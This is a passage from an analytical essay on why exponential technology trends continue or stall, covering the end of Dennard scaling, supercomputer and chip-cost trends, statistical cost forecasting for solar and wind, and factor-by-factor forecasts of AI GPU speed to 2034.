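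The wires were an exception from the start. A thinner wire has lower capacitance (it stores less charge per volt), but its higher resistance cancels the benefit, so signals take as long as before to travel along it. Dennard and colleagues warned that long wires would make it hard to take full advantage of faster transistors.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

The power that a circuit uses is proportional to

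f × C × V²,

where f is the number of times it switches per second, C its capacitance and V the supply voltage. Suppose that engineers shrink everything by κ but can't lower V. The capacitance of each circuit falls by κ, and κ² times as many circuits fit into the same area, so at an unchanged clock speed the power per unit of area rises by κ. To keep the chip as cool as before, designers have to slow the clock by κ or leave some of the circuits idle. The work that the chip can do with the same power then grows only by κ instead of κ³. Two-thirds of the logarithmic gain from shrinking disappears, even though density is rising as fast as ever.

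Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a certain threshold. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially but never reaches zero. How steeply it falls depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) gives an example in which raising the threshold by about 160 millivolts cuts the leakage a hundredfold. At that rate, halving a threshold of 0.4 volts would increase the leakage about 300-fold. Once the threshold can't fall further, lowering the supply voltage saves energy but makes the circuit slower.

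In 2005, Horowitz and colleagues found that the supply voltage had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation, when it was about 1.3 volts by their rule of thumb for earlier generations. Manufacturers had never followed Dennard's rule exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s because switching to a different type of circuit had already cut power about tenfold.

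Clock speed had doubled with each generation, although shrinking alone should have made transistors only about 1.4 times faster. Designers made up the difference, mostly by having the chip do less work in each clock cycle. Together with the other changes, this raised power per unit of area 30-fold. By 2005 designers had stopped shortening the cycle in this way and chips had stopped getting larger, so three contributions to progress ended within a few years of one another. Heat is a plausible common cause, since a larger chip also uses more power, but Horowitz and colleagues do not show that it stopped the growth in area.

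Specialists predicted this limit. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 1974 that leakage below the threshold "does not scale as desired". A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, cites a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, who discussed the problem in detail and expected it to remain manageable until 2004. According to the comment, it was much less clear whether anyone would find a way around it. These specialists predicted better than the lithography experts of 1977, perhaps because the input they treated as fixed was the temperature at which people use computers.

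Manufacturers did solve a different kind of leakage, through the gate's insulating layer. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports that this leakage became serious when the layer was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers redesigned the gate around materials such as hafnium oxide, which control the channel as well as a much thinner layer of silicon dioxide would. This let transistors keep shrinking after clock speeds had levelled off.

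### Slower programs and more cores

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) names power as the main reason why clock speeds stalled. Designers began to use the additional transistors for more cores, each of which can run a program of its own. But a second core doesn't speed up a program that can use only one. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, tracked how fast processors ran a standard set of programs (the dates are approximate, and the doubling times follow from the yearly rates):

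| Period | Growth in speed per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6 years |
| 2015–2018 | 3% | 23 years |

Speed rose about ninefold between 2003 and 2018. At the old rate of 52%, it would have risen about 530-fold. The last row covers only three years, so it is weak evidence about the rate since then, but the slowdown was already large by 2011.

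The number of transistors per chip held up better, though it also fell behind. Hennessy and Patterson find that Moore's law began to slow around 2000, and that by 2018 Intel's processors had about one-fifteenth of the density that doubling every two years would have produced, a lag of about eight years.

A list of factors drawn up before the break would have given little warning. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, attributes a roughly millionfold gain over forty years to four sources:

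| Factor | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1,300-fold | 49% |
| Number of cores | 32-fold | 24% |
| Instructions per cycle | 10- to 20-fold | 18% |
| Longer numbers (8 to 64 bits) | 4-fold | 9% |

The effective number of factors is about three, but Hennessy adds that Moore's law and Dennard scaling made all of these gains possible. Additional cores need transistors and power, and so does the circuitry that completes more instructions per cycle, which works partly by guessing what a program will do next. Hennessy and Patterson report that wrong guesses wasted an average of 19% of the instructions on one Intel processor. When power per transistor stopped falling as it used to, clock speeds stalled and the other ways of using transistors became harder to power.

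Amdahl's law also limits the gain from adding cores. If a program spends 1% of its time on steps that can't be split among cores, 64 cores make it at most 39 times faster, even though the chip has to power all 64.

### Did supercomputers keep their pace?

Supercomputers should be the best case for adding cores, because their programs can divide the work among thousands of processors. The TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest machines, has come out twice a year since 1993 and ranks them by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, found a sharp break in 2008 in the speed of the last machine on the list. The third row below uses the entry levels in TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026):

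| Period | Growth per year, last machine on the list | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2008 | 91% | 13 months |
| 2008–2015 | 55% | 19 months |
| 2014–2026 | 28% | 33 months |

Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines slowed later and by less. Their combined speed rose 84-fold between June 2013 and June 2026, or 41% a year, still less than half the rate before 2008.

Strohmaier and colleagues also divided the growth into two factors, using new machines without special chips such as GPUs:

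| Factor | Growth per year before 2008 | Growth per year after 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per processor | 45% | 45% |
| Processors per machine | 29% | 7% |
| Both together | 87% | 55% |

Speed per processor kept growing at the same rate even though individual cores had stopped getting much faster, because manufacturers put more cores on each chip. The added cores made up the whole loss, at least until 2014, so the strong form of the parallel-improvement argument held for this metric. The slowdown came entirely from the number of processors, which buyers were no longer increasing as quickly.

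In a later talk, reported by The Next Platform (2019), Strohmaier gave a seemingly different explanation, the end of Dennard scaling. The two explanations are compatible if electricity and money limit how many processors a buyer can add. *Sluggish Performance Growth May Portend Slowing HPC Market* (Feldman, 2017) reports that the highest power use of any machine on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017. LineShine, the Chinese machine that now leads the list, uses 42 megawatts. Feldman nevertheless thought the slowdown had no definitive cause. It long outlasted the recession that began in 2007, which some people blamed for it.

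Strohmaier's account also explains why the total slowed five years after the bottom of the list. The machines at the bottom mostly belong to companies, which bought less when new machines offered less for the price. Government laboratories have steady budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two and bought bigger machines. They could not keep extending the wait, so the total slowed too in 2013. If this is right, buying bigger machines can hide a physical limit for years, so a trend that is still on course may already have lost one of its causes.

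Money has also affected the latest figures. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that only 27 new machines joined the TOP500 list in November, the fewest ever, and that the list's total performance grew just 4.4% in six months. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the list's organisers attribute this to AI companies buying up memory and other components, not to slower technical progress. The TOP500 also counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which chip designers now favour less. El Capitan, second on the list, is 9.6 times faster on a related test that allows shorter numbers.

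### The rising price of each generation

All the factors in chipmaking also depend on the same revenue. When Moore co-founded Intel in 1968, a typical production machine cost about $12,000. In 1995 he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The new machines processed hardly any more wafers per hour, though each wafer had 16 times the area, so the equipment cost per unit area of silicon would rise about 60-fold. Chipmakers could afford this only because they were fitting so many more transistors into the same area.

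Factory costs rose in the same way. Moore wrote that factories under construction would cost more than $2 billion each, and that work on the first $3 billion factory would begin by 1998. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. At that rate, a cost of $3 billion in 1998 would grow to $57 billion in 2015 and about $380 billion in 2026. But Samsung announced a factory in 2015 that was to cost about $14 billion, which implies a doubling time closer to eight years. The comparison is rough because factories differ in size, but Rock's law clearly predicted too high a cost, and many other exponential extrapolations have also overshot.

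Growth in equipment prices has slowed as well. ASML's High NA machines cost $400 million, about 33 times the price Moore expected for the late 1990s. That means the price has doubled roughly every six years, compared with every three before.

Moore worried that costs were rising far faster than the industry's revenue, which could not outgrow the world economy forever. He concluded that finance would increasingly determine the pace of technical progress. If the trend of 1995 had continued, chips would have accounted for 10% of world output by about 2025. Moore said that much more than 1% would surprise him, and he seems to have been right. Reuters (2026) describes chipmaking as a trillion-dollar industry, and a trillion dollars is slightly less than 1% of world output.

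The benefits of finer lines and stacked chips multiply, but the two compete for the same money. High NA EUV lithography, which prints finer lines, is a current example. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, judges that its adoption now depends less on the optics than on whether chipmakers can justify the cost. TSMC openly questioned the price of the machines before committing to use them, and chipmakers spent years examining whether better packaging or stacking could reduce the need for them.

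### Eighteen times the research effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They treated its growth rate as constant, at a doubling every two years. To measure research effort, they divided the total research and development spending of chipmakers and equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers, which converts the money into an equivalent number of researchers. By 2014 this number was 18 times as high as in 1971. Growth per researcher had therefore fallen by about 7% a year, halving every ten years.

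A rough calculation shows how much of the trend this extra effort might explain. Density doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. If the work became 18 times harder, each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. With research effort fixed at its 1971 level, the first doubling would still have taken two years, but the tenth would have taken more than six. Density would have doubled only about ten times by 2014, increasing roughly a thousandfold instead of a few millionfold.

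This calculation depends on what counts as research output. The last doubling before 2014 added about a million times as many transistors to a given area as the first doubling after 1971, so each researcher had become far more productive in absolute terms. But percentage growth is the relevant measure for forecasting an exponential trend, because the forecast depends on how much research effort it takes to keep that percentage constant.

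The measure of effort is more open to criticism. Companies' research budgets also pay for designing new products, and a larger market supports more products whether or not density is harder to improve. Competitors also duplicate one another's work when they develop similar manufacturing processes at the same time. And because chipmakers used Moore's law as a schedule, they may have spent whatever they could afford to stay on it, in which case some of the increase may reflect growing revenue rather than growing difficulty. Bloom and colleagues still found a large decline in research productivity using narrower and broader measures of spending, but budget figures can't fully separate these explanations. The estimate of ten doublings is therefore probably too pessimistic. Even so, an 18-fold rise in effort is hard to dismiss as duplication, and a forecaster who extends Moore's law is also assuming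 that the effort behind it will keep growing.

### Moving effort from one factor to another

A shared pool of engineers and money can help a trend continue after one factor reaches its limit. Suppose that five factors contribute equally to growth and one of them stops improving. If the people working on it don't move to the other four, growth falls by 20%. If they do move, and progress is proportional to effort, growth doesn't fall. A more cautious assumption is that progress rises only with the square root of effort, because additional people get in each other's way or know less about the new problem. Growth then falls by 11%.

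Moving researchers from one factor to another doesn't help if total funding falls. Halving the budget halves the growth of every factor in the proportional case and cuts it by 29% in the square-root case, however many factors the metric has. Shared funding is one source of the correlation between factors that keeps a trend from becoming steadier as more factors are added.

Processor designers successfully shifted their effort after faster clocks and more cores had stopped giving large gains. They turned to chips built for particular kinds of work, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, which runs neural networks and came into use in 2015. Hennessy and Patterson report that it was 29 times faster than a general-purpose processor on six common tasks in Google's data centres and did more than 80 times as much work per unit of energy. Most programs can't run on such a chip, however, so the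 shift started a new trend for neural networks but didn't restore the old one for general-purpose computing.

Industry roadmaps help direct effort to whatever is lagging. The American chip industry's roadmap, which Moore cited in 1995, laid out what successive generations of manufacturing would require up to 2010. Later editions marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers and suppliers could see where a solution would be most valuable. Such coordination matters because many parts of the process are useless alone. Moore noted, for example, that finer lines bring their full benefit only if machines also get better at aligning each layer with the one below.

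Companies still plan this way. ASML and TSMC (2026) announced a joint effort to move the industry from 6-inch to 12-inch masks, which is meant to remove the limit on the area that High NA machines can expose at once. They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and the machines ready for production by 2033. No company could make the change alone, because mask makers, equipment suppliers and chipmakers all have to adopt the new size.

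A common plan also exposes everyone to the same mistakes and delays. The roadmap that coordinated progress in density also predicted 10-gigahertz processors, which never arrived. If the larger masks are late, every chipmaker will have to wait for them. If companies wrongly agree that a method has reached its limit, they stop improving it, as Christensen suspected had happened with some disk drive components.

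For now, demand for AI is driving improvements in many factors at the same time. Reuters reports that ASML's ordinary EUV machines are nearly sold out through 2027. The same demand pays for advanced packaging and taller stacks of memory. If demand fell sharply, work on all of these would probably slow together, however much room for improvement each still had.

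## How reliably exponential trends persist

Someone who can't tell which factors share a cause, or how long the funding will last, can still ask how often similar trends have continued. Farmer and Lafond studied this using only cost records, testing how well a technology's past costs predicted its later ones.

### Costs as a random walk

If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, their basic model is

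y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after a bad year costs keep falling at the old rate but from a higher level. Forecasters who draw a straight line through the data assume instead that costs will return to the line.

To forecast τ years ahead, one starts from the latest cost and adds the average past change τ times. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks pile up, and the drift itself is only an estimate from m past yearly changes, so any error in it repeats every year. The average squared error is

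K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The two terms are equal when τ = m. If the forecast covers a longer period than the record, most of the error comes from misjudging the trend. For a twenty-year forecast, the expression in brackets is 100 if the record contains five past changes and 32 if it contains 33.

Shocks in neighbouring years also tend to point the same way. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying a share θ of each year's shock over into the next, which changes the average squared error to

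K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ].

They set θ at 0.63, which nearly doubles the squared error at long horizons.

Their worked example is the solar module, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The 33 earlier yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the expected change in the logarithm is −1.7, so the middle forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15. The formula gives a squared error of 1.07 and therefore a standard deviation of 1.03. The 95% range runs from the middle forecast divided by 7.6 to the middle forecast times 7.6. The same calculation for other years gives:

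| Year | Middle forecast per watt | 95% range | Chance of no fall since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–$1.00 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20–$1.25 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–$1.26 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–$1.13 | 5% |

The method thus gives fairly high confidence that solar modules will get cheaper but leaves the size of the drop very uncertain. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report an actual 2023 cost of about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, which is slightly below the middle forecast and well inside the very wide forecast range.

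### Forecasts from past dates

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, or forecasting from past dates with only the data available then. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead, each based on the previous six years of costs. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Longer records also improved the forecasts by about the expected amount, at least up to the 16 yearly changes they mainly tested. This is good evidence that rates of improvement are fairly stable, because old data would mislead if the rates kept changing.

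Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors they had found, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. When they estimated θ from the individual technologies, the average was about 0.25, which predicted errors that were too small. This may mean that trends shift in ways the model leaves out, though the records are also too short to measure θ well. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than 11 years ahead.

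The number of forecasts overstates the evidence as well, because most of them overlap. American milk production accounts for about a fifth of them, although giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall results. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough to test a twenty-year forecast, and two of those, transistors and DRAM, are computer hardware.

### Does it help to know future production?

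In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used 51 technologies to compare extrapolation over time with experience curves, which use cumulative production instead of time. They gave the experience curves the true future production, a large advantage because no real forecaster knows it, but the experience curves still did only slightly better.

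Experience curves and extrapolation over time can give nearly the same forecasts because cumulative production grows very smoothly. Each year's output is a small addition to everything made before, so booms and slumps have little effect on the total. Lafond and colleagues derive a formula showing that if production grows about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only 22% as much as that of production itself. The logarithm of cumulative production therefore rises almost steadily with time. For solar modules, it rose by 0.318 a year and the experience curve had an exponent of 0.380, which multiply to a yearly fall in log cost of 0.121, the same as extrapolation over time gives.

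The two methods disagree once production speeds up or slows down. Our World in Data describes a study of military equipment in the Second World War, when demand rose because of the war rather than lower prices. Costs fell faster while production surged and more slowly afterwards, so production seems to have caused some of the fall. But Baumgärtner and Farmer note that a trend over time predicted costs there about as well as production did.

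Growth in production eventually slows. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) found that 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, spread along S-curves of very similar shape. Its forecasts of how widely a technology would spread were typically right to within a factor of two. As production levels off, an experience curve predicts a slower yearly fall in cost.

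There is some evidence of such a slowdown. Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, compared each technology's period of accelerating growth with its later period of steady growth. The yearly fall in cost was faster in the later period in only 6 of 19 records, although the fall per doubling of production was larger in 10 of 17. If faster and slower falls were equally likely, 6 or fewer of 19 would be faster about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence by itself, but the long hindcasts also lean towards slower progress.

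### Solar and wind power since 1990

In a November 2026 study, Baumgärtner and Farmer report that outcomes for renewable energy have so far typically fallen within the 95% ranges of forecasts made with Farmer and Lafond's method. Farmer helped develop the method, so this assessment is not independent. They could not usefully test the worldwide trends again, because solar and wind provide only two short records. Instead, they tested forecasts of how far each country's installation costs would differ from the world average. Two years ahead, the forecast and actual differences had a correlation of 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind.

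Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building a plant into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar power, both parts fell by about 12% a year. For wind power, turbine costs fell by 4% a year, but the other costs did not fall. They suggest that larger turbines, a major source of savings, are also harder to install.

In 2023, turbines made up roughly half the cost of a wind farm. If turbines keep getting 4% cheaper each year and the other costs stay constant, the total will fall by a third by 2050. If the total instead kept falling by 3% a year, as it has in the past, it would fall by 56%. With the other costs constant, wind electricity would approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar would continue down to about $8 in 2050. Solar would only fall to $12 to $15 if its cost depends on cumulative production and its growth slows.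 Its growth must slow, because at present rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036.

Past totals alone would not have shown this difference, because both technologies had become cheaper for decades. A test that treats every record as a random walk with its own drift does not account for a minimum cost.

### How technologies got into the data

These tests also cover a favourable selection of technologies. Most of Farmer and Lafond's data come from a Santa Fe Institute database of cost records collected from earlier publications. Researchers have more reason to publish an experience curve for a product that got cheaper than for one that did not. Lafond and colleagues, who used mostly the same data, warn of a "strong sample bias".

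About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals. Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they stop just before the oil shock of 1973 raised the price of the industry's raw materials. A record's end date can matter a great deal, because a disk-drive record ending in 2005, for example, would have missed the slowdown that followed.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically clear, including crude oil, gasoline, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. So even in this favourable collection, a fifth of the technologies had shown no clear progress. They also applied the test to each technology's complete record, including the years they then "forecast", so someone forecasting in 1970 could not have known which technologies would pass.

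This procedure is more likely to exclude a technology whose cost rises again than one whose cost stops falling. Suppose a cost falls by 10% a year for ten years and then stays flat for ten. Unless the data are very noisy, the average change is still clearly downwards, and the technology stays in the sample. If the cost instead climbs back to its starting point, the average change is zero and the technology will probably be dropped.

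The selection weakens the error formula less than it weakens the claim that a technology which has improved will go on improving, because a cost with no trend can also follow a random walk, with a drift of zero. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times with a random half of the technologies removed and found the same growth in errors. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few technologies in the sample, but this check can't correct for technologies that were never included. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024), which Farmer co-wrote, lists data selection bias among the practices that have made energy forecasts unreliable.

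### Airliner speed and nuclear power

Airliner speed would have looked like a good exponential trend in 1958. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres per hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 900, an increase of 4.7% a year. At that rate, airliners would have reached about 10,000 kilometres per hour by 2011, but the Boeing 787, which entered service that year, cruises at about the same speed as the 707.

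The obstacle was the steep rise in drag near the speed of sound, where shock waves form on an aircraft's wings. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned far more fuel per passenger than slower airliners, and many countries banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Manufacturers worked on fuel use and operating costs instead, and these continued to improve. A dataset of aviation costs could therefore include a long, steady improvement and miss the end of the trend in speed.

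The cost of nuclear power has risen in several countries instead of leveling off. In the United States, according to Farmer and Lafond, the cost of nuclear electricity generally rose two- or threefold over the period they examined, and for several decades experts' forecasts were too low by about a factor of three. Phenomenal World (2023) reports that construction costs also rose in Japan and West Germany between the 1970s and early 1990s, even as those countries built more plants. India and South Korea later kept costs flat or reduced them by 1 to 2% a year. A decline of 1 to 2% a year lowers costs by 18 to 33% over twenty years, compared with 92% at the rate solar modules improve.

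Slow feedback is one likely cause. A nuclear plant can take ten years from the first study to operation, as Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* points out, so testing a new idea takes about that long. If every generation of a design were 20% cheaper than the last, a ten-year cycle would lower costs by 2.2% a year and a two-year cycle by 10.6%. Abhishek Malhotra, who studies why some energy technologies improve faster than others, told the podcast Volts that engineers discover many of a plant's problems only after building it, because its parts interact in complicated ways.

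These difficulties explain slow progress better than they explain rising costs. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, costs never rise, even though linked parts are hard to improve. Stricter requirements probably caused part of the increase, since Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity safer and cleaner costs money. If so, the later plants were a slightly different product from the earlier ones, and measuring progress by cost per kilowatt-hour leaves out the added safety.

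### Testing whether many factors make a trend last

Hindcasts can show how far trends have continued and how wide a forecast's range should be, but not whether trends last because they have many factors, since the model doesn't include the number of factors. A technology with one factor and plenty of room to improve could produce the same record as one with six staggered factors. Tankwa (2026) argues in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that S-curves are regularities in data, not causes, and the same is true of exponential trends.

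To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare technologies with different numbers of factors. They could take a list from a fixed date, such as every product in a 1980 industrial survey, without removing the failures. For each technology, they would calculate the effective number of factors using only data from before that date, then measure how much its growth slowed over the next twenty years. If the parallel-improvement argument is right, trends with more factors should slow less on average.

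The technologies would also have to be similar in age, past growth and research spending. Otherwise, researchers might credit solar panels' progress to their many factors when the real reason was a growing market. Researchers would also need to record separately how strongly the parts depend on each other, because a nuclear plant has many parts but few that engineers can improve without changing others.

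Such a study would need far more data than anyone has used. Suppose 60% of trends with few factors slow sharply within twenty years, but only 30% of trends with many factors do. Researchers would need about 40 technologies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference. Farmer and Lafond had nine records long enough to test forecasts over that period, and detailed breakdowns like the one for solar modules are rare.

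An easier approach is to look at what happened within each technology when one factor stalled. If nothing else changed, growth should have fallen by the share that factor had been contributing. Memory chips after 1975 come fairly close to this prediction, whereas solar modules improved faster after efficiency gains slowed. Researchers would have to collect every stall they could find, including those that ended the trend, because people are more likely to remember the limits that an industry overcame.

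## Forecasting hardware limits factor by factor

To use the parallel-improvement argument in a forecast, someone has to put numbers on the factors that remain. This takes six steps:

1. Fix the metric, including the number format and what counts as one device.
2. Write it as a product of factors.
3. Estimate each factor's recent growth rate and its headroom.
4. Look for times or costs that add up, and for causes that several factors share.
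5. Allow for new factors that nobody has listed.
6. Compare the result with a simple extrapolation and with any physical ceiling.

The speed of a single AI chip is a good worked example because Dally's list divides its history into five factors, and NVIDIA has since released a chip, Rubin, that can serve as a first test.

### Which speed to forecast

Between 2012 and 2024, the throughput of a single NVIDIA GPU rose 5,000-fold, doubling every 11.7 months on average. Throughput here means operations per second in the GPU's fastest number format, with sparsity. The growth was steady. Dally (2023), in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*, charts a 317-fold gain over the first eight years, or a doubling every 11.6 months. The next four years brought another 16-fold gain, or a doubling every 12 months.

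Other metrics lead to other forecasts. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) held the number format fixed and found that speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years for 32-bit. Release prices doubled about every five years, which implies that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. The choice of metric also affects which factors belong in the product. For example, a second die doubles a GPU's speed but does not improve its speed per watt.

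### How much room each factor has left

The three factors on Dally's list other than number formats and complex instructions multiply to a 12-fold gain in 12 years, or a doubling every 3.3 years. That rate is a sensible forecast only if formats and instructions are both close to exhausted, and the case that they are is much stronger for instructions than for formats.

The energy overhead of preparing an instruction fell from 2,000% of the energy spent on arithmetic to 22% with the first matrix instruction and 16% with the next. By the time of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, it was about 11%. Removing an overhead of h makes the chip 1 + h times as efficient, so removing all of it would have made the chip 21 times as efficient at the beginning but would now make it about 11% more efficient.

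People disagree about how much further number formats can shrink. Del Sozzo and colleagues call it implausible that they could keep shrinking. Dally told the audience in Singapore that they could go "quite a bit less than four bits", and hinted that some of the methods would appear in future GPUs. Both may be right, since one more halving is more plausible than three. If going from 4 bits to 2 brought the same gain as going from 8 to 4, speed would double. Memory use would fall slightly less, by a factor of about 1.8, because of the scales stored with the numbers.

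Dally also sees promise in logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent. Multiplying two of them takes just an addition. In Dally's example, their worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for the usual floating-point numbers. Adding them is harder because the chip has to convert them first, but it can sum thousands of products before it converts the result.

| Factor | Gain, 2012–2024 | State of the factor | Plausible further gain by 2034 |
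|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32-fold | 4 bits | 2- to 4-fold |
| Complex instructions | 12.5-fold | 11% overhead left | 1.1-fold at most |
| Manufacturing process | 3-fold | Diminishing returns | 2.5-fold at the old rate |
| Sparsity | 2-fold | Half of the weights set to zero | 1- to 2-fold |
| Chip area | 2-fold | Two dies of the largest printable size | Depends on cost and power |

The figures in the last column are judgements, except the one for instructions. Leaving out chip area, the gains multiply to between 5.5- and 22-fold. Dally estimated in 2024 that better sparsity, number formats and data movement would make chips another ten times as efficient, but gave no date. Data movement is not one of the five factors, but it offers a good deal of room for improvement. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, reading a number from a small memory nearby takes about 5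 picojoules, and reading it from a memory spread over the whole chip takes about 50. The extra 45 picojoules carry the data and its address across the chip, so designers can save energy by keeping data close to where the chip uses it.

A tenfold gain is optimistic but has some experimental support. NVIDIA has built a small test chip that performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half of its inputs are zeros. The B200 performs about 17 trillion with sparsity, even though its manufacturing process is slightly newer. But the test chip reaches this efficiency only at its lowest voltage, where its clock runs at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of its top speed. A chip that worked this way would need far more silicon to match a GPU. The test chip also lacks the external memory and fast links that use much of a real GPU's power.

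### Forecasts for 2034

The next table starts from the B200 in 2024 and spreads each gain evenly over ten years. The last column gives the speed that each set of assumptions implies for 2026. Rubin's actual figure is 50,000 trillion operations per second.

| Assumption | Gain, 2024–2034 | Doubling time | Implied speed in 2026, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the manufacturing process improves, at its 12-year rate | 2.5-fold | 7.6 years | 24,000 |
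| Process, sparsity and chip area continue at their 12-year rates | 8-fold | 3.3 years | 30,000 |
| The same three continue, and formats shrink to 2 bits | 16-fold | 2.5 years | 35,000 |
| Dally's tenfold efficiency gain arrives, and process continues | 25-fold | 2.2 years | 38,000 |
| Formats and chip area stop, and all else continues at its 2020–2024 rate | 32-fold | 2.0 years | 40,000 |
| Process, sparsity and area continue, and a new factor adds 12.5-fold | 100-fold | 1.5 years | 50,000 |
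| Simple extrapolation of the total | 1,200-fold | 1.0 year | 83,000 |

The 32-fold forecast uses recent growth instead of the 12-year average. The step from 8 to 4 bits supplied one doubling of the 16-fold gain between 2020 and 2024, and the second die supplied another. All other factors together supplied the remaining fourfold gain, or one doubling every two years. This recent rate is more useful than the 12-year rates for sparsity and chip area, because each of those factors improved in a single jump and an average rate wrongly implies steady improvement.

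Rubin was faster than nearly all the forecasts that assume some factors are exhausted, but much slower than the old trend. A forecast of one doubling every 3.3 years was too low by a factor of 1.65, and simple extrapolation was too high by the same factor. Rubin did match the 100-fold forecast, but as far as anyone can tell this is a coincidence, because we can't tell from one chip which factors will matter over ten years.

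A doubling every two years seems a reasonable central forecast, with a plausible range of 8-fold to 100-fold by 2034. The true uncertainty may be wider, because the record for AI chips covers only 12 years. Farmer and Lafond's method gave a 95% range of about fourfold in either direction for a ten-year forecast of solar costs, even with 33 past changes to draw on.

Shared causes widen the range further, mostly by lowering its bottom end. All of these forecasts depend on companies continuing to spend on chip design. If research effort halved and growth fell by 29%, as in the earlier square-root example, the 32-fold gain would become 12-fold.

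These calculations matter most for predicting how fast a chip can generate text. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. If arithmetic speed slowed to a doubling every 3.3 years, it would grow about as fast as memory bandwidth. In the forecasts where arithmetic speed grows faster than that, memory bandwidth becomes an increasingly severe bottleneck.

### What a list of factors leaves out

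Without sparsity, Rubin does about 2.2 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per transistor as the B200. Its gain in speed did not come from smaller number formats or more dies, and sparsity adds less to its speed than to the B200's.

Part of this probably came from giving the favoured format more of the chip, as NVIDIA had already done by giving 8-bit integers less. Such reallocation is a factor missing from Dally's list, and it is limited because designers can take circuits away from other formats only once.

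A list of factors made in 2012 would look even less complete. The fastest GPUs that year used 32-bit numbers, simple instructions, no sparsity and a single die. NVIDIA did sell boards with two dies, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a relatively slow connection joined the dies on such early boards. A forecaster who considered only the manufacturing process, and predicted its contribution perfectly, would have forecast a threefold gain. The actual gain was 5,000-fold, and the other four factors supplied 87% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

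That history is a good reason to expect new improvements, but a poor guide to how large they will be. The GPUs of 2012 were badly suited to neural networks, and engineers spent the following decade fixing the mismatch. Today's chips are designed for AI from the start. A new kind of model could create another mismatch for engineers to fix, but nobody can predict when.

AI may also help engineers find improvements faster. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI used AI to develop its own chip, Jalapeño, and had a design ready for manufacture in nine months. Faster design could increase the number of improvements made to existing factors each year. But one chip is little evidence of how large that effect will be, and OpenAI worked with Broadcom, an experienced chip company.

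### Keller's hundredfold shrink

Keller's 2020 forecast for density is old enough to check. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he expected shrinking to bring a gain of "like a factor of 100" in "only 10 or 15 years". Density would have to double every 1.5 years to reach that in ten years, or every 2.3 years to reach it in 15.

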